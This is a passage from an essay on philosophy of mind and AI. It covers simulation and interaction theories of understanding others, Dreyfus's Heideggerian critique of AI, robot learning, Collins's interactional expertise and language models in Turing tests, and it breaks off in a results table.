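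Gordon's main argument for reuse is that a brain that can already plan would waste resources by also storing a theory of planning. He also cites evidence that watching someone else move can disturb one's own movements. Cédric Bouquet and colleagues found in 2011 that this interference was markedly stronger when the other person's movement had a visible goal. Gordon takes this to suggest that people use the same neural resources at the same time to act and to interpret the actions of others. This is some evidence of overlap, but it comes from movements, and a theory theorist can accept it while denying that the overlap extends to decisions about, say, tea or trains. The argument from efficiency is weaker, since evolution doesn't always find the most efficient solution. Engineers who build robots based on simulation theory face the same choice between reusing a planner and storing a theory.

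### Does simulation presuppose a shared world?

If the host uses one planning system both for her own actions and for interpreting the guest's, that system already contains a lot of information about the room. It would be wasteful to clear it all out whenever she tries to understand him. But if she never changed any of it, she couldn't understand a guest who differed from her in any way. Gordon thinks the brain leaves the information in place and corrects it only where a prediction fails. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the previous one and records only the differences.

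He calls the result agent-neutral coding, in which a planner by default codes a fact the same way for itself and for others. The planner needs to register that there is a puddle in the path, but it needn't mark this as a fact for itself or for someone else. This would account for how people usually explain actions. We say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle. Saying that she did so "because she believed there was a puddle" suggests that something was odd about the case.

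Suppose a man looking at his phone walks straight into the puddle. To make sense of this, an observer leaves the puddle out of the facts she uses to interpret him. Gordon calls this decoupling, and it amounts to treating the man as ignorant of the puddle. Attributing a false belief takes a further step. If a woman hides some treasure and somebody moves it while she is away, an observer predicting where she will look has to replace the fact that it has moved with an "as if" fact, that it is still in the old place.

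On this account, attributing knowledge takes no work, while attributing a false belief takes the most. Gordon cites a 2021 article by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues in support, which says that some non-human primates and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief, and that nobody shows the reverse pattern. The evidence on infants is less clear. Until about age four, children usually can't say where someone with a false belief will look. But in 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that fifteen-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached for a toy where she should not have expected it, and concluded that infants represent false beliefs. Gordon could agree with Goldman and Lucy Jordan, who think, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the infants only imagine the world from the actor's position, without judging that she believes anything.

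Saxe, who defends theory theory, told Gordon in 2020 that she agreed about the default: most everyday explanations appeal to facts and to what is valuable, and mental states come in as corrections. Gordon replies that this default follows automatically if we reuse our own planner, whereas a theory theorist has to add it. But some theory theorists have a reason to add it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Leslie supposes that an innate mechanism attributes beliefs that match reality unless another process overrides it, because this helps explain why three-year-olds fail the false-belief test. So agent-neutral coding fits simulation well but doesn't prove it.

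Gordon's proposal brings simulation closer to phenomenology than Goldman's does. Gordon's host doesn't begin by inspecting her own mind. She treats the table and the pot as there for both her and her guest until something goes wrong, so she doesn't need the kind of bridge Heidegger objected to. Gordon himself writes of a shared world, but it consists of whatever the host takes to be the facts. If the guest has never heard of the custom and turned his cup over to look at the maker's mark, her planner will still use the custom as if he knew it. For Heidegger, by contrast, the shared world isn't something one person's brain extends to others.

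The default also depends on people being alike. Gordon suggests that it worked well for most of human history because people mostly dealt with members of their own small group, who agreed about what was dangerous or worth having. Some differences are easy to correct for because they come from a person's location or role. A bear that looks harmless from a distant hill will frighten the person it is approaching, and a waiter can be expected to act as other waiters do. Gordon concedes that simulating people from very different cultures would require extensive corrections.

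So simulation doesn't strictly require a shared world. The stranger at the tea table can simulate the guest too. But the less he shares with the guest, the more he has to know about the guest to correct his simulation, and eventually he is relying on knowledge about how such people behave, as theory theorists say we all do. The host already relies on the custom in her own planning. She would turn over her own cup to refuse tea, so she reaches the right hypothesis about the guest without looking for it.

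### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that mental simulation is a kind of theorizing. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about physics. Dennett asked why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different.

Heal and Goldman replied that the host needs a theory to work out what a bridge will do, but because people are alike, she only has to let a similar process run in herself to work out what the guest will decide. Frank Jackson answered that she must then be assuming that the guest is similar to her, and that this assumption comes from a general principle about human beings, which is a piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simulationist reply to Jackson, that the similarity between two people may make a simulation succeed even if neither of them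 has thought about it, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure without knowing any chemistry.

Jackson could say that the host knows the principle tacitly. But on Martin Davies's account, which Heal (1994) discusses, we can credit a person with tacit knowledge of a theory only if we have evidence that each of its propositions corresponds to a separate element inside her that plays a causal role. Jackson would therefore need evidence that something in the host corresponds to the principle that people are alike, and the success of her simulation doesn't provide that evidence.

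This seems an adequate defense of simulation between similar people, but it does not answer Dennett's point about dissimilar ones. A machine that made decisions very differently from the guest would be in the same position as the host with the bridge. It could represent him only by using information about people, although it might do so very accurately. The same limit applies to a person who tries to predict the machine by putting herself in its place.

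Another objection is that simulation theory has trouble explaining some systematic mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simulator can go wrong either because her decision process differs from the target's or because she gives it the wrong pretend states. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols described experiments in which people repeatedly mispredicted others in the same way, although neither explanation seemed likely. Saxe made a similar argument in 2005. Theory theorists can easily explain such mistakes, since people with a false or incomplete theory of the mind would make them systematically.

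In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed studies in which influences such as the position of an object affected what people chose or did, though they gave other, reasonable-sounding explanations afterward. In a related experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave observers a general description of the situation and asked them to predict how the participants would react. The observers' predictions were statistically identical to the participants' reports, and just as inaccurate. If the observers had been running the same mental process as the participants, we might expect them to have predicted what the participants did. Instead, both groups seem to have relied on the same mistaken ideas about what influences people.

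A simulation theorist can reply that the observers had the wrong inputs. Someone who only reads about a row of objects doesn't see it, so the row can't affect her as it would in a shop. Goldman could also blame a mistaken theory without giving up simulation, because he accepts that we sometimes use theory to choose the pretend states that a simulation starts from. But these replies make simulation theory harder to refute, since a simulationist can explain almost any error by an unsuitable input. The most informative errors are ones that people would avoid if they consulted their own case. Suppose a child expects everyone who lacks a piece of information to get the answer wrong, although she would guess and sometimes be right. A false generalization explains this better than a simulation does. The curse of knowledge, by contrast, is the error we would expect from someone who simulates others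 without setting her own knowledge aside.

Many philosophers and psychologists now accept some mixture of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the consensus view but adds that the evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes.

### Interaction theory, and Husserl's place in the debate

Interaction theorists think both sides misdescribe the tea party by having the host observe her guest and work out what is hidden in his mind. They say she is talking to him, and hears his impatience in his voice and sees it in the way he sits. Much of her understanding, on their view, consists in responding to him as he responds to her.

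Shaun Gallagher, an interaction theorist, offers what he calls the simple phenomenological argument. If people regularly and explicitly simulated each other, they should notice themselves doing it. Yet when we talk to people, we rarely notice ourselves creating pretend beliefs, running them through a decision process and ascribing the result to them. De Bruin shows that Goldman was undecided about this. In 1989, Goldman wrote that, judging by introspection, we often seem to imagine ourselves in another person's place, but that it is far from obvious that we do so regularly.

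Simulation theorists usually answer that the process is unconscious, so experience can't tell us about it. Gallagher and Daniel Hutto reply that an unconscious process can't be simulation. According to Neemeh's *Husserlian Empathy and Simulationism*, they argue that at the level of neurons there is no first or third person and nobody using a model, and that neurons can't pretend. This argument works against anyone who defines simulation as pretense, but not against a definition based on resemblance and reuse, which a process could meet without any pretending. But such a process isn't what people ordinarily mean by putting themselves in someone else's shoes, so the familiarity of that experience can't count as evidence for it.

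Zahavi and Gallagher also draw on an older objection from Scheler, who argued that if I project the result of my own simulation onto you, I understand only myself in your situation. Gallagher adds that people's motives and beliefs vary so much that it's unclear how one mind could reliably model the rest. Simulation theorists have two answers. First, people differ less in how they see and reason than in what they want, so a simulator is very likely to be right about what another person can see from his chair. Second, people often do make the mistake Scheler describes, which is evidence that they simulate. The second answer is fair, but it doesn't explain how a simulator ever understands someone unlike her. For that, simulationists have to rely on her ability to adjust for their differences.

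There may also be less for either theory to explain. José Luis Bermúdez, as summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people can manage many encounters without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. A restaurant customer can get through a meal by knowing what waiters and diners do and in what order. In a household where everyone turns their cup over to refuse tea, the host may recognize the move and so need neither a simulation nor the calculation with the three goals. In Bermúdez's view, people start thinking about each other's beliefs and desires when such routines break down, for example if the guest turns his cup over and then looks longingly at the pot.

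Neemeh argues that Husserl is closer to simulation theory than to interaction theory, even though interaction theorists draw heavily on Merleau-Ponty, another phenomenologist. Pairing depends on similarity, and Husserl applies the same requirement to our empathy with animals. Neemeh gives dogs and chimpanzees as easy cases and snails and tapeworms as hard ones. A Venus flytrap closes on its prey with something like a mouth, but it is too unlike us for anyone to perceive it as having a mind. Husserl also starts from one person's experience, while interaction theorists start from the exchange between people.

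Neemeh acknowledges that Goldman requires a simulation to aim at duplicating the other's mental process, whereas Husserl's host duplicates nothing. Neemeh therefore puts Husserl nearest to theories that locate simulation in automatic brain processes, though Husserl knew nothing of these and thought that pairing could be consciously described. Husserl may be nearer still to Gordon, who also rejects any inference from oneself to others. Zahavi would resist even this comparison, since he denies that Husserl treats experience of oneself as a model of others. On both readings, Husserl still requires, as simulation theorists do, that the other be similar to oneself.

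### Does similarity help people understand each other?

Some of the best evidence for mental simulation comes from people who have lost a capacity themselves. In 2003, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they smelled something foul and while they watched films of disgusted faces. The same area, the left anterior insula, was especially active both times. People with Huntington's disease, which can damage this mechanism, have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognizing it in others' faces, although they still know what disgust is and can see the faces well enough. Knowledge and good eyesight therefore don't seem to be enough for recognizing disgust in a face. But people with Huntington's can still recognize disgust from things other than faces, which led Luca Barlassina to conclude in 2013 that simulation explains only part of the ability.

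These findings suggest that having the feeling oneself helps, at least for one emotion. They don't show whether two people understand each other better the more alike they are. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective* (2020). They told a story to one person, who retold it to a second, and so on along a chain of eight. Some chains consisted only of autistic people, others only of non-autistic people, and in the rest the two alternated. The autistic chains kept as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost detail significantly faster. This seemed to support the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because of a mismatch between them, not a deficit on one side.

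However, that experiment had only nine chains, with seventy-two people in all. Crompton and colleagues repeated it with 311 people in *Information Transfer Within and Between Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (2025). They expected the same result but found no significant difference between the mixed chains and the others. The larger study deserves more weight, so the earlier result is no longer good evidence that being of the same type helps people pass on information.

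The success of the mixed chains is weaker evidence against simulation theory than it may appear. Retelling a story mostly tests whether people can make themselves clear and remember what they hear, and a listener can do well without predicting anybody's decision. The participants also had much in common, including a language and a lifetime among other people, so their success may show that two people are easily similar enough for simulation. An artificial agent would differ from the person it simulates much more than any two participants differed from each other.

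## Can a machine acquire the practical skill that the lifeworld rests on?

A host who sees her guest turn his cup over usually puts the pot down without consulting anything she knows about cups. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the background consists of such know-how and that programmers could not replace it with stored facts. When he taught a course on Heidegger at MIT in the 1960s, students from the university's AI laboratory told him that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) looks back on this dispute and on later attempts to build machines based on Heidegger's ideas. These attempts bear on two of the four conditions of participation, a lived body and practical skill.

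### Why stored facts are not enough

Marvin Minsky expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing the facts was easy and that the main difficulty was determining which ones were relevant in a given situation.

If a computer stores a description of the tea party and the guest turns his cup over, the program has to work out which parts of its description are out of date. The cup has moved, but the teapot hasn't, and the train still leaves at six. The guest's wishes may have changed, or he may only have made them known. A person never considers most of these questions, but the program needs a way to tell which ones to skip. Researchers call this the frame problem, and Dreyfus regards it as one version of the relevance problem.

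Minsky proposed organizing the facts into "frames" (the shared word is a coincidence). Each frame describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, by listing its essential features and some default assumptions. A tea-party frame might include the default that a guest with an empty cup wants more tea, and an exception for overturned cups. Dreyfus points out that Husserl had already proposed a structure of this kind under the same name. He objects that it leads to a regress:

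1. To find the relevant facts, the program needs the right frame.
2. To find the right frame, it has to recognize what situation it is in.
3. To recognize the situation, it has to know which features of its surroundings are relevant.
4. If that knowledge also consists of stored facts, the program needs another frame to find them, and so on.

A programmer can stop the regress by making certain inputs trigger certain frames directly. The machine then selects a frame without consulting a stored description, as Dreyfus thinks people do through skill. So the regress counts against the view that the background consists entirely of facts, but it doesn't show that a machine is limited to facts.

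Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s mostly avoided the problem by working in micro-worlds, artificial situations in which they had decided beforehand what could be relevant. They hoped to extend their techniques to everyday life, but according to Dreyfus nobody succeeded.

Dreyfus's own example of everyday skill is a classroom. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners but attends to the chalk marks on the board. She takes for granted that what she writes there won't affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows". When the room gets too warm, she is drawn to open the windows. In his view, she learned this through experience that changed how the room looks to her, not by storing facts. A city likewise looks different to someone who has learned to find her way around it. Merleau-Ponty called this feedback between a person's experience and the world she perceives the "intentional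 arc".

### Pengi and Brooks's robots

In 1986, graduate students at the AI laboratory invited Dreyfus to give a talk on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*. One result was Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays the computer game Pengo, in which a player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi uses deictic representations, which pick out an object by its role in what the agent is doing, such as "the block I am about to kick". It treats any block in that role the same way, whereas an ordinary program might name every block and track its location.

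Agre compared this to Heidegger's account of the ready-to-hand, and Dreyfus admits that Agre understood that account better than he had in one respect, because Dreyfus had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of things, namely equipment. Pengi treats a block only as something to kick or get away from, which is closer to how someone absorbed in hammering treats a hammer. But Pengi responds by rule whenever a block of the right kind comes near, and it never learns. Its programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game.

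Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that had no internal map of their surroundings and instead kept checking their sensors, because he held that "the best model of the world is the world itself". If someone moves a chair, the robot has no record to correct. Dreyfus calls this an important advance, but adds that the robots, like ants, responded only to fixed features of their environment, and that Brooks had put off the question of learning. To such a robot, a chair is the same obstacle whether it is empty or somebody is about to sit on it. Dreyfus concludes that both Agre and Brooks avoided the frame problem without solving it.

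Brooks and Daniel Dennett then began a much more ambitious project, a humanoid robot called Cog that was supposed to speak, handle objects and protect itself. By 2007 it was in a museum and, according to Dreyfus, had met none of its goals. Dennett told him that the project had made slow progress on all of them and had lacked graduate students. Dreyfus instead blamed the assumption that one can get from insect intelligence to human intelligence by adding complexity. His brother compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. One abandoned project can't prove the assumption false, though Brooks himself wondered whether engineers were missing something fundamental about living systems.

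### A lifeworld for a short-order cook

Brooks had simplified the robot by letting it rely on the world. Agre and Horswill asked in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) what the world must be like for this to work. They define a lifeworld as an environment described in terms of the customary ways of doing things in it. A cat and a person may share a kitchen but live in different lifeworlds, because the space under a chair means something different to each.

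People arrange their surroundings so that they can make most decisions separately. Nobody can see germs, for example, so hospital staff wrap clean tongue depressors in paper and treat any in the trash as dirty. A nurse can then tell whether one is clean without knowing its history. Similarly, a driver who always keeps a flashlight in the car doesn't have to plan for a nighttime breakdown before every trip. Agre and Horswill suggest that the driver thinks of it as "the flashlight I keep in the car", a deictic representation like those in Pengi, rather than as one particular flashlight among others.

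They illustrate the idea with Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. The kitchen contains materials and tools. A material changes in only one direction, so an egg goes from fresh to broken, beaten, cooked and, if left on the heat, burnt. A tool such as a whisk gets dirty, but the cook can always clean it. Toast makes no plans and has no memory of what it has done. At each step it picks a material it is already cooking and looks up the next action in a table. If the action requires a clean whisk and the whisk is dirty, it cleans the whisk first. In one run, Toast put butter in a pan for an omelette, started some toast while the butter melted, and set the table while the bread was in the toaster.

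This looks like careful scheduling, but it follows from the way the kitchen works. If there are twelve eggs and each can be in any of five states, the eggs alone can be in 5¹², or about 244 million, different combinations of states. A kitchen with one egg has only five, and in each of them there is at most one useful thing to do. Agre and Horswill prove that a rule for the small kitchen can be turned into a rule for the large one:

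rule for the large kitchen = A ∘ p ∘ π

The symbol ∘ means that the steps apply from right to left. First, π picks out one egg. Then p, the rule for a kitchen with one egg, gives the next action, such as beating an egg that is already broken. Finally, A translates this into an action on the chosen egg in the large kitchen. The method works because beating one egg leaves the other eleven unchanged.

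Toast still has to choose which egg to work on. If it picked any uncooked egg at each step, it might break one after another and never finish an omelette. Agre and Horswill gave it a convention so that it doesn't have to remember which egg it was using. In the original version, an egg belongs to a current order if it is no longer whole. In a later version, the eggs in use are on the counter or in the pan and the rest are in the refrigerator, so any egg Toast sees on the counter is one it should be cooking.

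An overturned teacup can serve the same purpose. A host who leaves the room and comes back can see from the cups who wants more, without having to remember. A machine could use such conventions too, as long as everyone kept to them. But if a customer put a fresh egg on Toast's counter to show it to a friend, the program would treat it as part of an order. Agre and Horswill acknowledge that people often depart from customary uses, for example by prying open a lid with the handle of a spoon, and leave modeling this to later research.

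Agre and Horswill take the word "lifeworld" from the sociology of Schutz and Thomas Luckmann. Their version keeps the familiar uses of things and the customs that go with them, but leaves out the person for whom the world is there. In Toast, the cook, the oven and the customers are all objects that perform actions. The oven transfers heat and the customers place orders, so nothing in the program corresponds to the difference between the cup and the guest. Unlike the host in Husserl's account, Toast doesn't represent anyone else's point of view. Agre and Horswill informally discuss shared kitchens and offices, where people tell each other when they borrow something, but their mathematics covers only how a single agent's actions change the states of things.

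These omissions matter less for their purpose of finding the simplest machinery for a given job. Toast shows that some of a cook's apparent skill may come from how the kitchen is organized. But Dreyfus's complaint about Pengi also applies to Toast, because the programmers decided which differences between eggs could matter, and the system relies on conventions that somebody else worked out.

### Wheeler's hopes and Freeman's rabbits

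The philosopher Michael Wheeler was more optimistic than Dreyfus. In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), which Dreyfus reviewed in 2007, Wheeler wrote that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging from work on embodied agents. He thought the success of this science would do more to vindicate Heidegger than the failure of the older AI.

As Dreyfus quotes him, Wheeler didn't want to give up representations entirely. He preferred action-oriented ones, which contain little information and are tied to a particular action and to the agent's position. For example, a robot might represent a cup as something within reach of its left hand, without recording its coordinates in the room. Wheeler thought the brain's contribution to an action would involve no representations in extreme cases. In other cases, representations would work together with the body and the surroundings.

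Dreyfus replies that an agent with many action-oriented representations still has to find the relevant ones, so the frame problem returns. He complains that Wheeler, instead of offering a solution, asks readers to trust his informed intuitions. But Wheeler could answer that the agent's physical interaction with its surroundings selects the representation, so no further representation is needed to do so. Dreyfus thinks Wheeler is right to look for an answer in such interaction, but they disagree about whether representations have any place in our most basic dealings with the world.

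Dreyfus turns to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman for a model that does without representations. Freeman had spent years recording brain activity in rabbits. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, such as a carrot, and its success strengthens the connections that were active in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells. When the rabbit later encounters a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb settles into one of several stable patterns, which Freeman calls attractors, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He argues that the pattern reflects what the smell has come to mean for the rabbit, such as something to eat, and does not represent a carrot. Learning a new smell slightly changes all the other patterns, whereas a computer stores a new item at its own address without changing the old ones.

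If Freeman is right, the rabbit doesn't have to search a store of facts to find out what matters, because its past successes have already shaped how it responds. Dreyfus thinks this removes the frame problem for people as well. His hardest case is a bettor who normally considers a horse's age, jockey and past performance, but who also sees why it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. Dreyfus says this ability no longer seems mysterious, but a model of how rabbits respond to familiar smells doesn't explain how someone connects pollen with a bet for the first time.

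Freeman also programmed his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus welcomed this as a possible step toward a Heideggerian AI. In a note, he even suggests adding reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its actions according to the reward it expects, to explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot. So he did not reject computers or machine learning as such. His remaining objection was that things matter to us because of our needs, our size, our ways of moving and our culture. A program would need a detailed model of a body very much like ours, with its pleasures and pains, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one. (The sociologist Harry Collins disputed how much of a body is needed, while enactivists add that it must be a living one.)

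### What learned robot control shows so far

To give robots common sense, engineers now train neural networks on examples, including recordings of people performing tasks, instead of writing down facts. A vision-language-action model, for instance, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" and produces movements.

Many such systems use the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian reading of machine learning by a data scientist, examines how a transformer handles relevance. It calculates a score for how strongly each part of its input bears on the part it is processing, then turns the scores into weights:

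weight of item i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score of item i, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. In a simplified example, a tea robot gives the overturned cup a score of 2, the time of the guest's train a score of 1, and the pattern on the tablecloth a score of 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cup then has the most influence on what the robot does, and the tablecloth has a little.

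Training has already set the weights that produce the network's scores, so the network needs no further rule to tell it which rule applies. This avoids Dreyfus's regress of frames. Shakeri concedes that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, since Dreyfus doubted that computers would beat chess champions or handle ambiguity. But a network that avoids the regress may still learn the wrong weights, which tests in unfamiliar surroundings can reveal.

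*Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* (Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso, 2025) cites a talk by the roboticist Dieter Fox about robotic arms that learn by copying many human demonstrations. The arms do well in familiar settings, but their performance can fall sharply if an object has moved slightly or the tablecloth has a different pattern. A robot that fails for this reason has learned to treat something irrelevant as relevant. Dreyfus would have expected this kind of mistake, even though the robot stores no list of facts.

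However, Fox gave the talk in 2024, and robots may have improved since then. Marzena Bielecka and Andrzej Bielecki offer a more recent assessment in Philosophical Problems in Science (2025). They think that machines classify simple objects well and are fairly good at working out how the objects in a scene are related, but that algorithms for understanding what a scene means are at a very early stage. A robot would need this understanding to judge, for example, whether the agents it detects are partners for a task or, in a war zone, a threat. This is expert opinion without test results. Neither source gives a success rate for robots in homes they were not trained in, so we can't tell from them how much household skill the robots of 2026 have.

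To measure that skill, independent testers would have to take robots into unfamiliar homes and choose the tasks after training. They would also have to record why a robot failed. One that drops a cup because its gripper slips has a different problem from one that takes away the plate of a guest who is still eating. If the testers counted every empty table as a success, the second robot would pass. They would also have decided beforehand what was relevant, as the programmers of micro-worlds did.

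### Which claims could a robot refute?

Such tests could refute at least one of Dreyfus's predictions, that a machine could not learn to act intelligently in our world without a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours. He would be wrong if robots without such a model dealt sensibly with a wide range of households, including their interruptions and odd customs. Failures would support him only weakly, because a robot may also fail for lack of training data or dexterity. His older claim that stored facts would not produce common sense has held up better, since engineers have made much of their recent progress by turning to learning instead.

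He also claimed that a skilled person leaving a room doesn't experience the door as a door, but is simply drawn to go out. On his account, she feels tension when her grip on a situation is poor, and relief as it improves. A robot's success rate can't show whether it feels any of this.

But some of what Dreyfus says about this tension doesn't depend on feeling. He compares it to a radio beacon that signals only when an airplane strays from its course. The beacon guides the plane even while it is silent. Similarly, a person may be sensitive to small errors without noticing any tension. A robot could have this sensitivity, and testers could measure it by moving a cup while the robot was reaching for it. The only thing such a test could not measure is the experience of being drawn to act.

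Shakeri accepts that the engineering succeeds but denies that this amounts to having a world. In his view, a transformer calculates relevance but doesn't care about it. It puts everything on a single scale, so all differences in significance become differences of degree. It can represent a 60 percent chance that a guest wants no more tea, but it can't recognize that some situations call for a commitment instead of a probability. Shakeri attributes this to a lack of what Heidegger calls care (*Sorge*), without which a system has no reason to question the goal it is optimizing.

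He presents this as an interpretation of the mathematics and doesn't claim that it literally describes the machine, which limits what it can prove. Calculation alone also can't rule out caring. Dreyfus was willing to count a computer model of a rabbit's brain as a step toward Heideggerian AI, and that model calculates too. If the rabbit cares about the carrot and the transformer doesn't care about the teacup, that is more likely because the rabbit needs to eat. Heideggerians also disagree about how far neural networks are from human understanding. Loyola Cortés (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y comprensión*, thinks they come closer than symbolic programs to an understanding rooted in practice.

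The condition of a lived body similarly has two parts. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, argue that connecting a language model to sensors and motors is far from enough, because the model would move the robot like a puppet. They want the body to shape how the robot perceives and learns. For example, a humanoid robot and a four-legged one need quite different movements to open a door, and a person whose hands are full can work out how to use her elbow. Engineers can test whether a robot learns what its own body can do. But Husserl's lived body is also felt from within, and a robot might learn this without feeling its body in that way.

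### Raising robots among people

Sandini and colleagues propose a different way to make robots skillful. Their "baby" robot would start with minimal abilities and learn among the people it will work with, accumulating first-person experience by acting and seeing what happens. A standard robot, by contrast, is mass-produced and then adjusted to its user. It relies on a model trained on other agents' performances, which Sandini and colleagues call third-person knowledge.

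They give two main reasons for preferring the baby robot. First, it can learn about causes by acting. A system that processes thousands of recordings may learn that tilted cups and wet tables go together, but a robot that tilts a cup itself can find out that the tilting made the table wet. They cite research suggesting that four-year-olds already experiment in this way. Second, people remember selected episodes, such as surprising or emotional ones, and adapt them to new situations. A robot that did the same would need much less data than one whose designers tried to cover every environment and task in advance.

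The robot would also rehearse actions with the same model of its body that it uses to carry them out. This resembles the reuse that simulation theorists describe. Sandini and colleagues hope that people and robots with similar cognitive structures would understand each other better. They still see a use for large models. A robot could consult one as a person consults a manual, and fit the answer into what it had learned for itself.

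Dreyfus gives another reason to think upbringing matters. As Loyola Cortés explains, he held that people pass on the background mostly through everyday practices, without stating any rules. In his example, American adults playfully provoke babies to get an active response, while Japanese mothers cuddle them more and value quiet, and the babies behave differently before they can speak. The example generalizes broadly about two countries, but it illustrates how someone can acquire a custom that nobody has put into words. A robot that grew up in the host's household might learn about overturned cups when it reaches for the pot and she waves it away.

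The comparison with babies is weakened by the fact that babies get hungry, like being held, and learn partly because they care how their parents respond. Sandini and colleagues mention curiosity and emotional drive among the things that could make an episode worth remembering, so their robot would need something with the same effect from the start. They are arguing for a direction of research, and they say both kinds of robot are still decades from practical use.

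It is also unclear how much the upbringing contributes. A factory-trained robot could keep learning in its new home, and a manufacturer could copy everything the host's robot had learned into a thousand others. The copies would know as well as the original what to do when a guest turned his cup over. If practical skill is the ability to deal with things in use, they would have it. But none of them would have met the host, so a copy could have the skill that comes from living among people without having had a place among them.

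## Can a machine enter the shared world through language?

The British sociologist Harry Collins thinks that people can master the language of a practice by talking with its practitioners. Someone with this ability, which he calls interactional expertise, can discuss the work as a practitioner would but can't necessarily do it. For example, a child who grows up among sailors may talk sensibly about trimming a sail without ever having touched one. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) writes that, in some senses, "language contains practice". If so, a machine might enter the shared world through conversation, with little or no body of its own.

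### Fluency without practice

Collins tested the idea on himself. He spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein predicted, without learning enough mathematics to do their work. According to the essay *Faking versus making*, which retells the story, physicists then had to decide which of two sets of answers came from Collins and which from a physicist. Collins reports passing such tests convincingly twice. He calls them imitation games because a member of one social group tries to pass as a member of another.

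In an experiment that Collins and his colleagues published in 2006, color-blind people tried to pass as people with normal color vision, and the judges mostly failed to pick them out. As a control, people without perfect pitch claimed to have it, and the judges usually caught them. Collins's explanation was that color-blind people have heard others talk about red and green since childhood, whereas few people grow up hearing talk about perfect pitch.

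Collins's most extreme case is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and at sixty she had never used her hands for anything. Other people had read to her all her life, and she spoke fluently about a world she had hardly touched. Collins argued against Dreyfus that if she had acquired common sense through language, then a speaker needs only enough of a body to take part in conversation.

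Dreyfus replied that Madeleine had much more of a body than a computer does. She had an inside and an outside, could be moved around by other people, and had physical and emotional feelings. He thought this gave her enough in common with others to empathize with them and, to some extent, share their way of encountering things. The end of Sacks's story supports Dreyfus a little, because it shows that Madeleine's hands were capable of more than anyone had known. She eventually reached for a bagel that a nurse had left just beyond her grasp, and she later became a sculptor.

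Collins also conceded part of Dreyfus's point, that a language as a whole depends on the bodies of the people who speak it. Creatures without hands, for example, would never have developed a language for grasping and pouring. But he argued that an individual member of the community can learn the language with hardly any of that body. He and Dreyfus then disagree only about how much of a body the individual needs.

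### Why language models are a new test

Every human speaker has some kind of body and grew up with other people, so cases like Madeleine's can't settle how much of her understanding came from language alone. Language models come closer to showing what language alone can teach. Engineers train them to predict how texts continue, using more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the early models had no senses. If such a model could discuss sailing as well as the sailors' child, Dreyfus would have to explain how it managed without even Madeleine's body, and if it couldn't, Collins would have to explain why so much language wasn't enough.

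The test has two limitations. People with bodies wrote the text, so a model's success would still depend partly on bodies, as Collins's concession allows. Collins also learned about gravitational waves mainly by talking, while a model learns mainly from writing.

Collins thinks that language models come nearer to human socialization than any earlier kind of AI. In his view, the power of language removes much of the need for a robot body, but the models still lack an upbringing. A child first learns to speak in a small group whose members call the same thing by the same name every time, and Collins speculates that this gives the child its first idea of truth. A model skips this stage and is, as he puts it, "born into a body of text", in which conspiracy theories appear alongside chemistry. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One did not exist, as far as he could tell, and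 two had titles that were altered versions of the titles of other people's books.

Collins argues that consciousness would not solve this problem. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and learns about the world only from the internet. The child would be conscious, but without guidance about what to read, it would not form a stable world. Dreyfus might answer that the child would still get hungry and cold, which would give it a better start than a model has.

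Collins suggests that a family might one day bring up a machine that understood speech and recognized objects, so that it would hear from a few people it can trust before it hears from everyone. The "baby" robot of Sandini and colleagues is a similar idea, but they want their robot to learn about causes by tilting cups itself.

### Passing for human

Collins used to be more skeptical. In a review of his book *Artifictional Intelligence*, Baum (2020) reports that Collins argued deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not produce human-level intelligence, especially in language. There was evidence for this at the time. Collins recalls that machines did very badly in a contest based on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The teapot doesn't fit in the basket because it is too big," where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to.

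Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report a result that would have been hard to reconcile with the book. They ran two randomized, preregistered experiments on separate populations. Each interrogator held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

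| System | How often interrogators judged it to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a prompt to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt | 56% |
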